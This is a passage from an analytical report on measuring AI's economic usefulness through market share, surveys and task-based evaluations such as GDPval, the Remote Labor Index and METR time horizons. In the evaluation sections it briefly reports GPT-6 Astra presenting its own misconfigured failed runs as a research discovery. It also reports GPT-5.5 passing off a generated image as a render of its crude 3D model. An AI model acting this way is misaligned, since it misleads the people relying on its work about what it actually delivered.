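With θ at 2.74, an average share of 1.6% and growth of 1.03 standard deviations a year, the formula predicts a fall of 2.78, which would leave a version with 6% of its original share. The measured fall due to competing models was 2.56, which leaves 8%. This comparison is a useful test because θ comes mainly from differences between versions, while the decline is in a single version's share over time. The formula also worked on average across twelve separate uses, but it failed for translation, where it predicted a loss of about 3% a week and leading versions lost nothing over their first year.

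The records of 277 applications show that the decline happens because application makers replace the model inside their products, rather than because old applications fade while new ones grow. A new leading version typically became one of an application's ten most-used models within a week of reaching OpenRouter. A company whose spending on one version falls by 90% in a year may just be upgrading.

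### The case of Claude Fable 5

Claude Fable 5 looks like a counterexample to this pattern. In August 2026 Ramp called it "the best AI model to ever hit the market". But over the previous month it made up only 6% of the tokens Ramp's customers bought from Anthropic, and 11.4% of their spending on Anthropic's models. In July it brought in about 75% as much money as GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's leading model, at roughly twice the price per token. Ramp concluded that for businesses "more performance is not worth the price tag".

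The demand equation gives a rough idea of how surprising this is. If Fable 5 earned 0.75 times as much as Sol at twice the price, it sold 0.375 times as many tokens. The natural logarithm of 0.375 is −0.98. With λ at 0.69, the doubled price accounts for −0.69 × ln 2, or −0.48. The remaining −0.50 means that Fable 5 sold about 40% fewer tokens than one would expect of an equally capable model at that price. If it was more capable than Sol, it should have sold more than that, so other causes must explain a shortfall of at least 0.50 in the logarithm.

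The calculation is only illustrative, because the estimates come from OpenRouter's customers and the sales figures come from Ramp's. It also leaves out the equation's separate terms for Anthropic and OpenAI, so some of the gap could reflect how popular each company is.

Comparing Fable 5 with another Anthropic model avoids that last problem. Willison (2026) lists Ramp's July figures for ten Anthropic models, with Opus 4.8 at 28.0% of spending and Fable 5 at 8.0%. (The ten add up to only 63%, so these are probably shares of spending on all developers' models.) Fable 5 cost twice as much per token as Opus 4.8, so buyers bought about 0.14 times as many Fable 5 tokens, or −1.95 in natural logarithms.

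How much of each gap the price explains depends on λ, the less certain of the two estimates.

| Value of λ | Effect of the doubled price | Left to explain compared with Sol | Left to explain compared with Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.69 (main estimate) | −0.48 | −0.50 | −1.47 |
| 0.87 (from price changes) | −0.60 | −0.38 | −1.34 |
| 1.39 (from margins, one version) | −0.96 | −0.02 | −0.98 |
| 1.87 (from margins, whole range) | −1.30 | +0.32 | −0.65 |

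If λ is about 1.4, price alone explains why Fable 5 sold less than Sol. But none of these values of λ explains why Fable 5 sold so much less than Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model from the same company.

The interrupted launch is one possible reason. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June and suspended it on 12 June to comply with a US export-control order (Vercel, *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens*, 2026). Access resumed on 1 July. Companies may have hesitated to depend on a model that had just been unavailable for nearly three weeks. On Vercel's service, daily use quickly returned to its earlier level, but nine in ten of the teams using Fable 5 in July had not used it before the suspension. Either the early users had moved on, or few teams had found time to try it in the first three days.

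The model was also new. Buyers on OpenRouter take about five and a half weeks to make half of their eventual move to a better model, so one month's sales would understate demand for Fable 5 and overstate demand for Opus 4.8, which companies had already built into their software. But if slow switching were the explanation, Fable 5's share should have kept rising. Hammond (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive* that it didn't, and that it was still about 11% of Ramp customers' spending on Anthropic in late August. Concern about another suspension had also faded by then, according to Hammond.

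Data rules probably had a more lasting effect. LiteLLM's *Day 0 Support*, a guide for programmers, explains that on some cloud services customers had to agree to share their prompts with Anthropic, which could keep them for up to 30 days. A hospital or law firm might refuse such terms however capable the model was. Kharazian told Hammond that retention rules imposed by the US government had held Fable 5 back. Nobody has published an estimate of the size of this effect. Comparing Fable 5's share among companies that handle confidential records with its share among companies that don't, such as game studios, would give some idea.

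Fable 5's safeguards look less important. When a request about cybersecurity or biology triggered them, Opus 4.8 answered it instead. This happened in under 5% of sessions, according to an Anthropic figure reported by LiteLLM. Even if Fable 5 lost 5% of its tokens this way, that would account for only −0.05, a tenth of the smallest gap with Sol under the main estimate. Security companies might have avoided the model, but they are a small part of the market.

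The analysts and investors Hammond interviewed mostly blamed the price and the fact that older models were good enough. Miles Clements, a partner at Accel, which has invested close to $1 billion in Anthropic, said that "most people don’t need to operate at the frontier." This is a plausible reason for the equation to go wrong, because the equation gives an extra unit of capability the same effect at every level. If a model already completes 99% of a company's routine tasks, a better one can add little. In the earlier $20 example of the buyer's rule, that last 1% is worth only 26 cents a task.

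Cheaper models also caught up with Fable 5 quickly. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 on 24 July at half the price of Fable 5. It scored 61 on Artificial Analysis' broad index, slightly more than Fable 5, according to *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse*, a news digest from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Fable 5 had therefore led Anthropic's models on that index for only about six weeks, and it had been unavailable for nearly three of them. *Has corporate AI spend reached an inflection point?* (Nusca, 2026) reports that OpenAI cut Sol's price by 20% in August. The cut made Fable 5 two and a half times as expensive as Sol.

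Hammond reports that Opus 5 had overtaken Fable 5 in spending by late August. Based on benchmarks and prices, Opus 5 should sell more tokens but not bring in more money. With λ at 0.69, an equally capable model at half the price should sell 1.6 times as many tokens, for 0.8 times the revenue. Either buyers are more sensitive to price than the main estimate implies, or something besides price reduced Fable 5's sales.

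Vercel's customers were keener on Fable 5 than Ramp's were. On Vercel's service, where switching also takes one line of code, Fable 5 took 13.2% of all spending in July, second only to Opus 4.8. Anthropic's models took 65.1%, so Fable 5 accounted for about 20% of spending on Anthropic, nearly twice its share among Ramp's customers. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) also gives figures that make Fable 5 look less expensive. Its price per token was up to twice Sol's, but running Artificial Analysis' full set of tests cost only 64% more.

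Companies kept buying expensive models despite Fable 5's slow start. Frontier models' share of the tokens bought by Ramp's customers fell from a peak of 53% in August to 45% in early September. But Kharazian reports that the Opus, Fable, Sol and Astra models accounted for 69.5% of spending in October, up from 67.7% in September. Anthropic has since released Fable 5.2, but the October figure combines Fable with the other three lines, so it doesn't show whether companies have become more willing to buy the most expensive Claude models.

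### When market share ranks capability

Shares of tokens and shares of spending can give opposite rankings. On Vercel's service in July, DeepSeek processed nearly a third of the tokens that coding agents used, while Anthropic received more than 80% of the spending. Tunguz calculates that about 84% of tokens on OpenRouter go to models that score more than 10% below the best available. In one week of August, 80% of the volume he counted went to six models with an average price of $0.50 per million tokens, compared with $20 for Fable 5.

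The demand equation predicts heavy use of cheap models, even though its buyers care a great deal about capability. With λ at 0.69, a model at one fortieth of the price can be 0.93 standard deviations less capable, or about eleven months behind the frontier, and still sell as many tokens.

Spending is usually the better guide to capability. Adding ln(price) to both sides of the equation turns tokens into spending:

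**ln(spending) = θ × capability + (1 − λ) × ln(price) + other terms**

If λ were exactly 1, price would not affect revenue, and among versions with the same controls, the one with the most revenue would be the most capable. Estimates of λ range from about 0.7 to 2, so price still distorts a ranking by revenue. But it distorts a ranking by tokens more whenever λ is above 0.5, as it is in all of these estimates.

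Even so, spending data can't show which of two similarly capable models is better. Solving the equation for the capability gap between Fable 5 and Sol puts Fable 5 anywhere from 0.18 standard deviations behind (with λ at 0.69) to 0.12 ahead (with λ at 1.87). Spending data would be more useful for comparing models a full standard deviation apart, because a fifteenfold difference in sales is hard to explain by price alone unless the price gap is enormous.

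A fair comparison also requires that both models have been on sale for a couple of months, long enough for buyers to switch but not so long that one model is obsolete. Buyers should be using them for the same kind of work, preferably hard work such as programming, since buyers of trivia answers barely respond to capability. The models should also be offered on similar terms. Aubakirova and colleagues left xAI out of a chart of programming use because the company had given its model away for a time, while Fable 5's data rules would have made it rank too low.

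Market share also can't measure progress in AI as a whole, because it depends only on how models compare with one another. If every model on OpenRouter became one standard deviation more capable and prices stayed the same, the equation would predict no change in any model's share. Buyers might do far more with AI, but that would appear only in total use and spending.

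## What firms and workers say in surveys

Payment records miss firms that use free AI tools, and a provider's usage logs cover only its own customers. Surveys can reach everyone else, but their results vary widely. Kharazian (2025), in *Business AI adoption grew 2% in July*, reports that 43.3% of Ramp's customers paid for AI in July, while the US Census Bureau's business survey found that 8.4% of firms used it.

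### Why the Census Bureau found so few firms using AI

The Census Bureau surveys about 1.2 million businesses in rotating groups, questioning each one every twelve weeks. Until November 2025 it asked whether they had used AI in the previous two weeks "in producing goods or services", so a restaurant that used ChatGPT to write advertisements could reasonably answer no. Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* quotes the Bureau's account of interviews in which some people who had answered no were using AI for hiring or accounting. European data suggest that such cases were common. According to the St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026), only about 21% of EU firms that use AI use it in production, while 35% use it in marketing and sales.

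In November 2025 the Bureau began asking about "any of its business functions" instead, and the measured adoption rate rose from about 10% to 17%. Ramp had long blamed the old question for the gap between the Bureau's rate and its own. But 45% of Ramp's customers paid for AI that month, so the new wording closed only about a fifth of the gap, from about 35 percentage points to 28.

Much of the rest comes from which firms each source covers. The Census Bureau counts every firm once, and most American firms are tiny. The table takes its firm and employment shares from *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026). Its rates of AI use come from *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026), which charts the Bureau's data up to early October 2026.

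| Employees | Share of firms | Share of employment | Firms using AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 49 | 95% | 26.6% | 21 to 24% |
| 50 to 99 | 2.6% | 7.6% | 27.9% |
| 100 to 249 | 1.5% | 9.7% | 33.5% |
| 250 or more | 0.9% | 56.2% | 40.7% |

Counting each firm once gives an adoption rate of about 23%. Weighting firms by number of employees gives about 34%, which is roughly the share of workers whose employer uses AI. The second figure is probably too low, because it treats a firm with 300 employees like one with 300,000. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), which draws on the individual survey answers, reports 18% of firms and 32% when weighted by employees for the winter of 2025–26.

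Ramp also counts each firm once, so its higher rate must come from having unusual customers or from counting AI use differently. Its large share of software companies can't fully explain the gap, because even among its accommodation and food customers the rate was 33.0% in September 2026, well above the roughly 24% of all American firms that told the Census Bureau they used AI. A restaurant that chooses Ramp's software to manage its spending is probably keener on technology than most restaurants.

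The person who fills in the Census form may also not know whether colleagues use AI. At the end of 2025, 10 to 11% of respondents answered "do not know". Even if all their firms used AI, the adoption rate would have been only about 29%, compared with 46.6% in Ramp's data. Non-response could matter more. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) report a response rate of around 10% for the Bureau's detailed AI questions that winter. The sample was still large, at about 117,000 businesses, but nobody knows whether the businesses that didn't respond use AI more or less.

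The adoption rate has since risen steadily. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a table of Census results published by the healthcare consultancy Kent Applied, shows it rising from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026. Ramp's rate is much higher but also rose, from 45% in November to 55.9% in September.

The Census Bureau then changed its question again because of an executive order from President Trump. Since 19 October 2026 it has asked about "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)". The measured rate dipped to 24.2% and then rose to 25.0%. The dip was smaller than several earlier movements between surveys, so it may mean nothing. According to IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* (2026), 13.9% of businesses are now unsure whether they use AI, though nobody has established that the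 new name is the reason. Any effect of the name is hard to isolate because the Bureau also added examples such as marketing and coding, which might prompt more people to say yes.

Surveys of workers and executives give much higher figures than the Census survey's 18%. In November 2025, 41% of American workers said they used generative AI at work, though only 12% had used it daily in the previous week. That month the Atlanta Fed surveyed executives, whose answers implied that 78% of the workforce was employed by firms using AI. Allen thinks the main reason for such differences is that the surveys sample and count different things. Weighting by employment, however, raises the Census figure only to 32%, which closes less than a quarter of the gap with the Atlanta Fed's figure. Executives may also know more about their firms than whoever fills in the Census form, and Allen suggests that senior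 leaders feel pressure to report AI use as a sign of efficiency.

### The claim that 95% of pilots fail

*The GenAI Divide*, a 2025 report by Project NANDA at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, concluded that 95% of organisations were getting no return from generative AI. This is the best-known negative figure on business AI. The researchers reviewed more than 300 publicly announced AI projects, interviewed people at 52 organisations and surveyed 153 senior leaders at industry conferences.

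The report found that about 60% of organisations had evaluated an AI tool built for a particular task, 20% had piloted one and 5% had put one into use successfully. A quarter of the organisations that ran a pilot therefore succeeded (5 / 20), so the figures don't support the 95% failure rate for pilots that journalists usually reported. Most of the organisations in that 95% never ran a pilot. By comparison, nearly 40% of organisations reported that they had deployed a general chatbot.

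The definition of success was also demanding and rather vague. For task-specific tools, users or executives had to notice a marked or lasting effect on productivity or profit. A tool that saved some unmeasured time would not qualify, nor would one whose benefits came after a slow reorganisation, as the J-curve describes. The sample was small. If the 5% refers to the 52 organisations with interviews, it represents about three of them. The report is decent evidence that few companies had turned custom AI tools into visible profits in early 2025. It doesn't measure how often the technology failed at the work, and the models have improved greatly since.

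Andreessen Horowitz disputed the 95% figure in April 2026. *Where Enterprises are Actually Adopting AI* (Tan, 2026) calls it "hard to believe" and reports that 29% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, are paying customers of a leading AI startup. A company counted only if it had signed a contract, completed a pilot and put the product into use. Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI startups, and outsiders can't check the total because it relies partly on private data from startups and the firm's own conversations, along with public information.

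Even if it is right, the 29% figure doesn't contradict a 95% failure rate. Suppose each company runs seven pilots and each pilot has a 5% chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is:

**1 − 0.95^7 = 0.30, or 30%**

A large company can easily run seven pilots, so a very high failure rate per pilot could produce almost exactly the figure in Tan's article. Also, the article counts paying customers, while the questions in the MIT report were about returns.

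In 2025, S&P Global Market Intelligence reported the widely quoted figure that 42% of companies had abandoned most of their AI initiatives, up from 17% a year earlier. It also reported that the average organisation scrapped 46% of its trial projects before putting them into use. Some of those projects surely disappointed their buyers, but a firm that sensibly runs many cheap trials will also abandon most of them. Cloudera's 89% figure for 2026 is no easier to interpret, because it combines scaled-back and redesigned plans.

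### What executives report about productivity and jobs

Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. They found that 69% of firms used AI, but nine in ten executives reported that it had no effect on employment or productivity at their firm over the previous three years.

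The nine in ten firms that reported no effect include firms that don't use AI. If the 31% without AI all reported no effect, then about one in seven of the firms with AI (10 / 69) noticed one. The three-year period also began in early 2023, when ChatGPT was new, so the answers are weak evidence about the models of 2026. Small gains would also be easy to miss. If 40% of a firm's staff use AI and each saves 2% of their working time, the firm saves 0.8% of its total working time, and few executives could detect that among everything else that changes in three years.

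The same executives expect AI to raise productivity by 1.4%, raise output by 0.8% and cut employment by 0.7% over the next three years. These forecasts are consistent with one another, since a 0.8% rise in output and a 0.7% fall in employment would raise output per worker by about 1.5%. The productivity gain is modest, at under 0.5% a year, about a quarter of the 1.8% a year that Anthropic calculated from its transcripts. Employees, unlike the executives, expect AI to increase employment at their firms, by 0.5%.

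The Census Bureau's results on jobs are similar. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that in the winter of 2025–26, 2.3% of firms said AI had increased their employment over the previous six months, 2.0% said it had reduced employment and 95.7% reported no change. The answers were almost the same two years earlier, when far fewer firms used AI.

McKinsey's 2026 survey makes AI look more profitable. Benaich (2026), in *AI adoption in 2026*, reports that 37% of McKinsey's 1,719 respondents, in 97 countries, credited AI with some increase in operating profit. McKinsey surveyed them in May and June, about six months after the academic survey, and 36% of them worked for organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue. Large organisations run more projects, so they have more chances to find a profitable one. Respondents could also credit AI with "some" increase because of one successful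 project, even if their company lost money on the others.

### How much more technical workers think they produce

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers and founders. It asked about both speed and value, because people who work faster may spend the time they save on less important tasks.

In METR's survey, the median respondent reported working about three times as fast with AI. METR also asked in three ways how much AI increased the value of respondents' work, including how long equally valuable work would have taken without AI and how many copies of the respondent without AI an employer would need as a replacement. The median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times as much value. On one of these questions, respondents also estimated a multiplier of 1.3 for March 2025 and forecast 2.5 for March 2027.

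METR gives several reasons to doubt the size of these gains. An earlier METR experiment found that developers greatly overestimated how much time AI saved them. METR's own staff, who knew about that result, reported smaller gains in value than any other group. They may have been more realistic or may have overcorrected. Respondents also gave noticeably different answers to two value questions that should have matched. For example, if last month's work would have taken two months without AI, then a month without AI should produce half the value.

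The researchers also examined seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. They found public work from two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains. This is a reason for caution about the claim in Tan's article that the best engineers at Andreessen Horowitz's portfolio companies have become 10 to 20 times as productive. These engineers may be exceptional, but they and their investors have reasons to give a high number.

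METR's sample also over-represents people interested in AI. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, while its staff and their contacts responded far more often. The median gain is therefore more representative of AI enthusiasts than of programmers in general.

METR tried to compare these beliefs with what people would give up. The median respondent said they would sacrifice 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month, but nobody had to pay, and some people named more than their entire estimated salary. Employers also receive much of the benefit of employees' extra work, so the amount an employee would pay may be far below the tool's value to the firm. METR suggests repeating the question with a real chance that respondents lose access for a month, which would give their answers consequences like those of a purchase.

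### Whether users can tell the best assistants apart

Awan, Munaf and Noor (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, asked users of seven AI chat assistants to rate each one they had used on a five-point scale. They received 388 responses in late 2025 and based the ratings on a second wave of 237. Satisfaction scores for Claude, ChatGPT and DeepSeek were statistically indistinguishable, although their benchmark performance differed.

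The satisfaction ratings for Claude and ChatGPT were statistically indistinguishable, which rules out a very large gap but not a moderate one. About 45 people rated Claude and about 140 rated ChatGPT. If individual ratings typically varied by one point, the averages would have had to differ by roughly half a point to pass the strict test the researchers used. On a five-point scale, that is a big difference between two good products.

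Satisfaction also depends on what people expect and what they use the product for. Someone who mostly asks for recipes may give the top rating to an assistant that would fail at difficult programming. ChatGPT users who started with it rated it 1.34 points higher than those who switched from a competitor, a larger difference than most product changes could plausibly make. Habit may explain this, or people who had already left one assistant may be harder to please. Buyers on OpenRouter respond much more strongly to capability, but they mostly build software.

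The researchers recruited respondents mainly through Reddit and professional networks, and almost 80% used AI daily. Of those who gave complete answers, 82.4% used two or more assistants. A payment record might show only one of them, since the others could be free.

### What surveys are good for

Surveys are most useful for facts that people know but computers don't record. In the Census Bureau's AI supplement, Bonney and colleagues found that 66% of firms with AI used it only to help people with their tasks, without replacing any tasks or creating new ones. Invoices for the software wouldn't show how firms used it. Only a survey can show whether a firm that has bought no AI considered it too expensive, too unreliable or irrelevant to its work.

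Firms also predict their own adoption quite well. In the winter of 2025–26, their answers implied that 22% would be using AI six months later, and by late July the rate was 21.8%. Managers know about the purchases they have already approved. The executives' productivity forecasts deserve less trust, because most of the executives had not yet seen the effects they were predicting.

Self-reports are least reliable when people have to imagine what would have happened without AI. A lawyer can easily remember using Claude on a contract last Tuesday, but has to guess how long the work would have taken without it, and may forget the hour spent correcting the draft. Social pressure can also distort answers, and Allen points out that its direction has probably changed. Soon after ChatGPT appeared, employees had reason to hide their use from employers who worried about security, while many now have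 reason to exaggerate it. A rise in reported use between 2023 and 2026 could therefore partly reflect people becoming more willing to admit it.

METR recommends asking managers, or people who study productivity inside a company, instead of relying on workers' opinions of their own output. Managers can compare several employees and see which work turned out to matter. But they may have chosen the tool themselves, which would give them their own reasons to think it worked.

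## Evaluations built from real work tasks

A task-based evaluation gives an AI system a piece of work that a professional has also done, then either compares the two results or uses the time the professional took to measure how hard the task was. It doesn't rely on workers' guesses about how much time AI saves them. The best-known examples are OpenAI's GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and METR's time horizons.

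### GDPval

OpenAI introduced GDPval in September 2025. Experienced professionals in 44 occupations, including law, nursing and financial analysis, wrote tasks based on their own work. For each task, they supplied the necessary files and a finished product, such as a legal brief or a spreadsheet. The full set has 1,320 tasks, of which OpenAI published 220. Other professionals in the same occupation compare the human's product with the model's without knowing which is which, and pick the better one or call a tie. A model's score is the share of comparisons it wins or ties.

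In the first results, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, scored just under 48%. Perrett and colleagues report that GPT-5.2 had reached 74.9% by early 2026. Much stronger models have come out since, so the top score today is presumably higher.

GDPval scores a model by comparing its work with a human's, so the score doesn't measure how often the model's work is acceptable. A model that narrowly lost every comparison would score 0% even if all its work were usable, and a model can also win because the human's work was poor.

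The choice of occupations also matters. OpenAI chose them by their contribution to American GDP. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) call this a mistake because AI affects the economy so unevenly. Their benchmark, GDPx, has 206 tasks in 11 fields where they expect the best models to matter most, such as chip design, law and quantitative trading. In late November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra led with only 19.3%, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 at 16.4%.

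### The Remote Labor Index

Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* uses complete freelance projects. The work came from 358 freelancers on Upwork, an online marketplace, and 240 of 550 projects passed a review for quality and completeness. Each project has the client's brief, the input files and the product a professional delivered. The projects include 3D models, floor plans, animations, audio and web apps. The median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200.

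Three evaluators compare the AI's work with the professional's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. A project that is nearly right gets no credit. When the index launched in October 2025, the best agent passed six of the 240 projects (2.5%). Nearly half of the failures involved amateurish work, and more than a third missing or unfinished files.

By July 2026 Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8% (38 projects), Claude Opus 4.8 8.3% and GPT-5.5 6.3%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The spending limit had also risen since the first models were tested, from $30 a project to $50, or $150 for Fable 5, and a second AI agent now criticised each draft so that the first could revise it. Some of the rise from 2.5% therefore comes from the set-up. That matters less if the question is what a careful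 buyer could get from these models today.

### METR's time horizons

METR's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that a model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the model six times on each task and fits a curve, which can be written as:

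**chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)**

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the model's horizon, and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the model's chance of success is one half.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, put Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon at around 50 minutes and found that the longest horizon had been doubling about every seven months. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, reached about five hours, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. By May 2026 METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

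In November 2026, METR published an update with much longer and more open-ended tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon, the length of task models can finish, is doubling every 3.6 months. At that rate it grows tenfold in a year, compared with about threefold if it doubled every seven months.

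Buyers usually need a model to succeed more than half the time. In the 2025 paper, horizons at 80% reliability were about a fifth as long as those at 50%. If that still holds, b is about 0.86, and a model with a 40-hour horizon at 50% reliability would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a person eight hours and 96% of the time on tasks that take one hour.

The growth trend in AI time horizons is more certain than any single horizon estimate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data while allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by no more than 10%, but a systematic error in those times as large as the typical difference between people would shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3. A reported horizon of 40 hours could then be 17 or 92. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*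 (Fithian, 2026) found that a task that takes a person 30 minutes is hardly more difficult for AI than one that takes two minutes. Progress from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than progress from 30 minutes to five hours, although each is a tenfold increase.

### Why they can disagree about the same model

GPT-5.2 matched or beat professionals in 74.9% of GDPval comparisons but passed only 2.5% of RLI projects. Most of the gap probably comes from the tasks rather than the scoring rules, since both evaluations compare the model's work with a professional's. GDPval mostly calls for documents, spreadsheets and slides, while many RLI projects require the model to operate 3D, video or audio software and deliver a consistent set of files.

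METR's curve doesn't transfer to freelance work either. On that curve, a model with a 40-hour horizon would have about a 75% chance of completing an 11.5-hour software task, the length of the median RLI project. The best RLI score so far, from a somewhat earlier model, is 15.8%. When the Center for AI Safety sorted projects by how long they took people, the models' success didn't fall as projects got longer. Models still fail at transcribing a piece of music, which a skilled person can do quickly, but they finish in minutes some coding and digital art that would take a person hours. An outsider therefore can't convert a time horizon into the share of a firm's work that a model can do.

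Tasks also differ in how messy they are. METR's tasks have clear instructions and mostly produce results that software can score. METR reports that performance drops substantially when people judge the whole result instead. The November update included tasks that depend more on judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

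Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes the harshest comparison. OpenAI and Google have measured their models' time horizons, meaning the length of task a model can complete, on work within their own companies. For the same models at 80% reliability, horizons extrapolated from METR's results were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The extrapolations start from general benchmark scores, so they aren't METR's own measurements. Some of the companies' tasks may also have been impossible for anyone, as Naam discusses. Still, measurement error alone probably doesn't explain gaps this large, which suggest that horizons are much shorter on messy work.

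Partial credit can make a model seem more capable of a job than it is. Harvey, which sells AI software to law firms, released its Legal Agent Benchmark in May 2026. A model gets credit for a task only if its work meets every criterion (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026, *Initial Results on Legal Agent Benchmark*). One task, a report on which of a company's contracts a takeover would affect, has 57 criteria. Harvey argues that a report identifying eight of ten risks "is not 80% useful; it is materially incomplete" (quoted in Clawdbytes, 2026).

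Artificial Analysis runs its own version of the legal test. The leader, OpenAI's Astra for Law 6.2, meets 94.4% of the criteria but passes only 20.8% of the tasks, largely because passing a task requires meeting all of its criteria. A model with an independent 94.4% chance of meeting each of 57 criteria would meet all of them only about 4% of the time (0.944^57). The actual pass rate is higher, presumably because errors cluster in the harder tasks and some tasks have fewer criteria.

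Epoch AI found much the same when it tested models on its own staff's work. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met 65% of the standards Epoch sets for employees, yet Epoch would have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for revision. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a token limit so low that 22% of runs couldn't return an answer, then presented those failures as a discovery about the models it was testing.

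The number of attempts also affects how many tasks a model completes. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and varied on the rest. Suppose it succeeded half the time on that last group, for an overall success rate of 50%. Six attempts would then produce at least one success on about 66% of the tasks, because the model always fails on a third of them. If each attempt had an independent 50% chance of success on every task, the figure would be 98%. Extra attempts help a buyer only if someone can tell which one succeeded.

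### What a successful task costs

A buyer pays for failed attempts as well as successful ones, so a more useful figure than the price per attempt is:

**cost per success = (price per attempt + checking cost per attempt) / success rate**

Harvey reported testing Claude Opus and its own further-trained version of Kimi K2.6, a cheaper Chinese model, on 100 legal tasks. The Kimi version passed 15 tasks for $84 in total, or $5.60 per success. Opus passed 14 for $954, or about $68 per success. The twelvefold difference in cost per success is too large to be luck, though the one-task difference in scores could easily be.

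These figures don't include the cost of having a lawyer read the work. The last column of the table adds a hypothetical $100 of a lawyer's time for each attempt, and the last row adds an invented third model.

| Model | Success rate | Price per attempt | Cost per success without checking | Cost per success with checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvey's version of Kimi | 15% | $0.84 | $5.60 | $672 |
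| Claude Opus | 14% | $9.54 | $68 | $782 |
| Better, more expensive model | 30% | $20 | $67 | $400 |

Once the firm pays for checking, Harvey's model is only 14% cheaper than Opus, and the most expensive of the three models is the best choice. A cheap model therefore makes sense when the firm can check the work quickly, and a more capable one when checking takes a professional's time. This calculation somewhat overstates the cost of using all three models, because a lawyer may need only a few minutes to fix a draft that misses one criterion.

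If Fable 5 had spent the RLI's full $150 limit on every project, each accepted project would have cost about $950. The true figure is lower, because the testers set the limits so that most projects would finish within them. But Fable 5 would have to average less than $32 per attempt to match the $200 that a client paid a human for the median project, not counting the cost of checking the work.

Checking the work can also be difficult. In one RLI project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom that was supposed to show its 3D model. It had made the picture with an image generator, and the actual model was crude and misshapen. A client would have had to open the 3D file to notice. Automated checking doesn't yet solve the problem. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge that matched human verdicts on older models, but it passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted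 only 6.3%. The judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it may be good enough for choosing between them.

Rare, expensive errors are even harder to measure. Suppose an AI system saves a firm $50 on each task but makes a $100,000 mistake once in a thousand tasks. The mistakes cost an average of $100 per task, so the firm loses an average of $50 per task by using the system. An evaluation with 240 tasks would have only a 21% chance of including at least one such mistake. The errors may also be hard to notice. Perrett and colleagues traced the wildly wrong answers in their repeated statistical assignment to subtle mistakes, such as weighting the data incorrectly.

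These evaluations also leave out the cost of connecting a system to a firm's software and satisfying the firm's auditors. The Decoder's *Frontier Radar #2* points out that such costs are substantial but seldom come up in public debate about AI and productivity. A firm's payments don't show them well either, because its own staff do much of the work.

### How evaluations compare with market signals

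An evaluation can provide evidence about a new model much sooner than the market can, because testers can start before the model goes on sale. METR says its roughly 1,000 runs per model should take about a day, though broken software and checks for cheating usually extend this to a week or two. Buyers take longer to move to a better model, even on OpenRouter. Evaluations are often late too. The latest published RLI results cover models that their developers have since replaced. Fable 5's suspension in June interrupted its test after 218 of the 240 projects, according to The Decoder.

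Evaluators also control the conditions. Every model gets the same tasks, whereas Fable 5's sales depended on its price and data rules as well as its abilities. But the results can still depend on choices the evaluators make. Vals AI, which also runs Harvey's legal test, warns that its scores aren't comparable with those of Artificial Analysis. Kan and colleagues publish two GDPx rankings, one of which leaves out the fields where safety filters sometimes stop a model from attempting the task.

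Market data covers more kinds of work than evaluations do, because buyers also try AI on work that no evaluator has thought to test. The RLI covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories and excludes any project that involves talking to the client, which rules out tutoring and customer service. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, February 2026) reviews GDPval, the RLI and a third evaluation, APEX-Agents. Brand and Burnham expected progress on all three to accompany real usefulness, but thought the tasks too well defined and self-contained for a high score to mean that AI could take over a whole profession. Market data is less detailed than evaluations, since a company's bill seldom shows which work the AI did or whether it succeeded.

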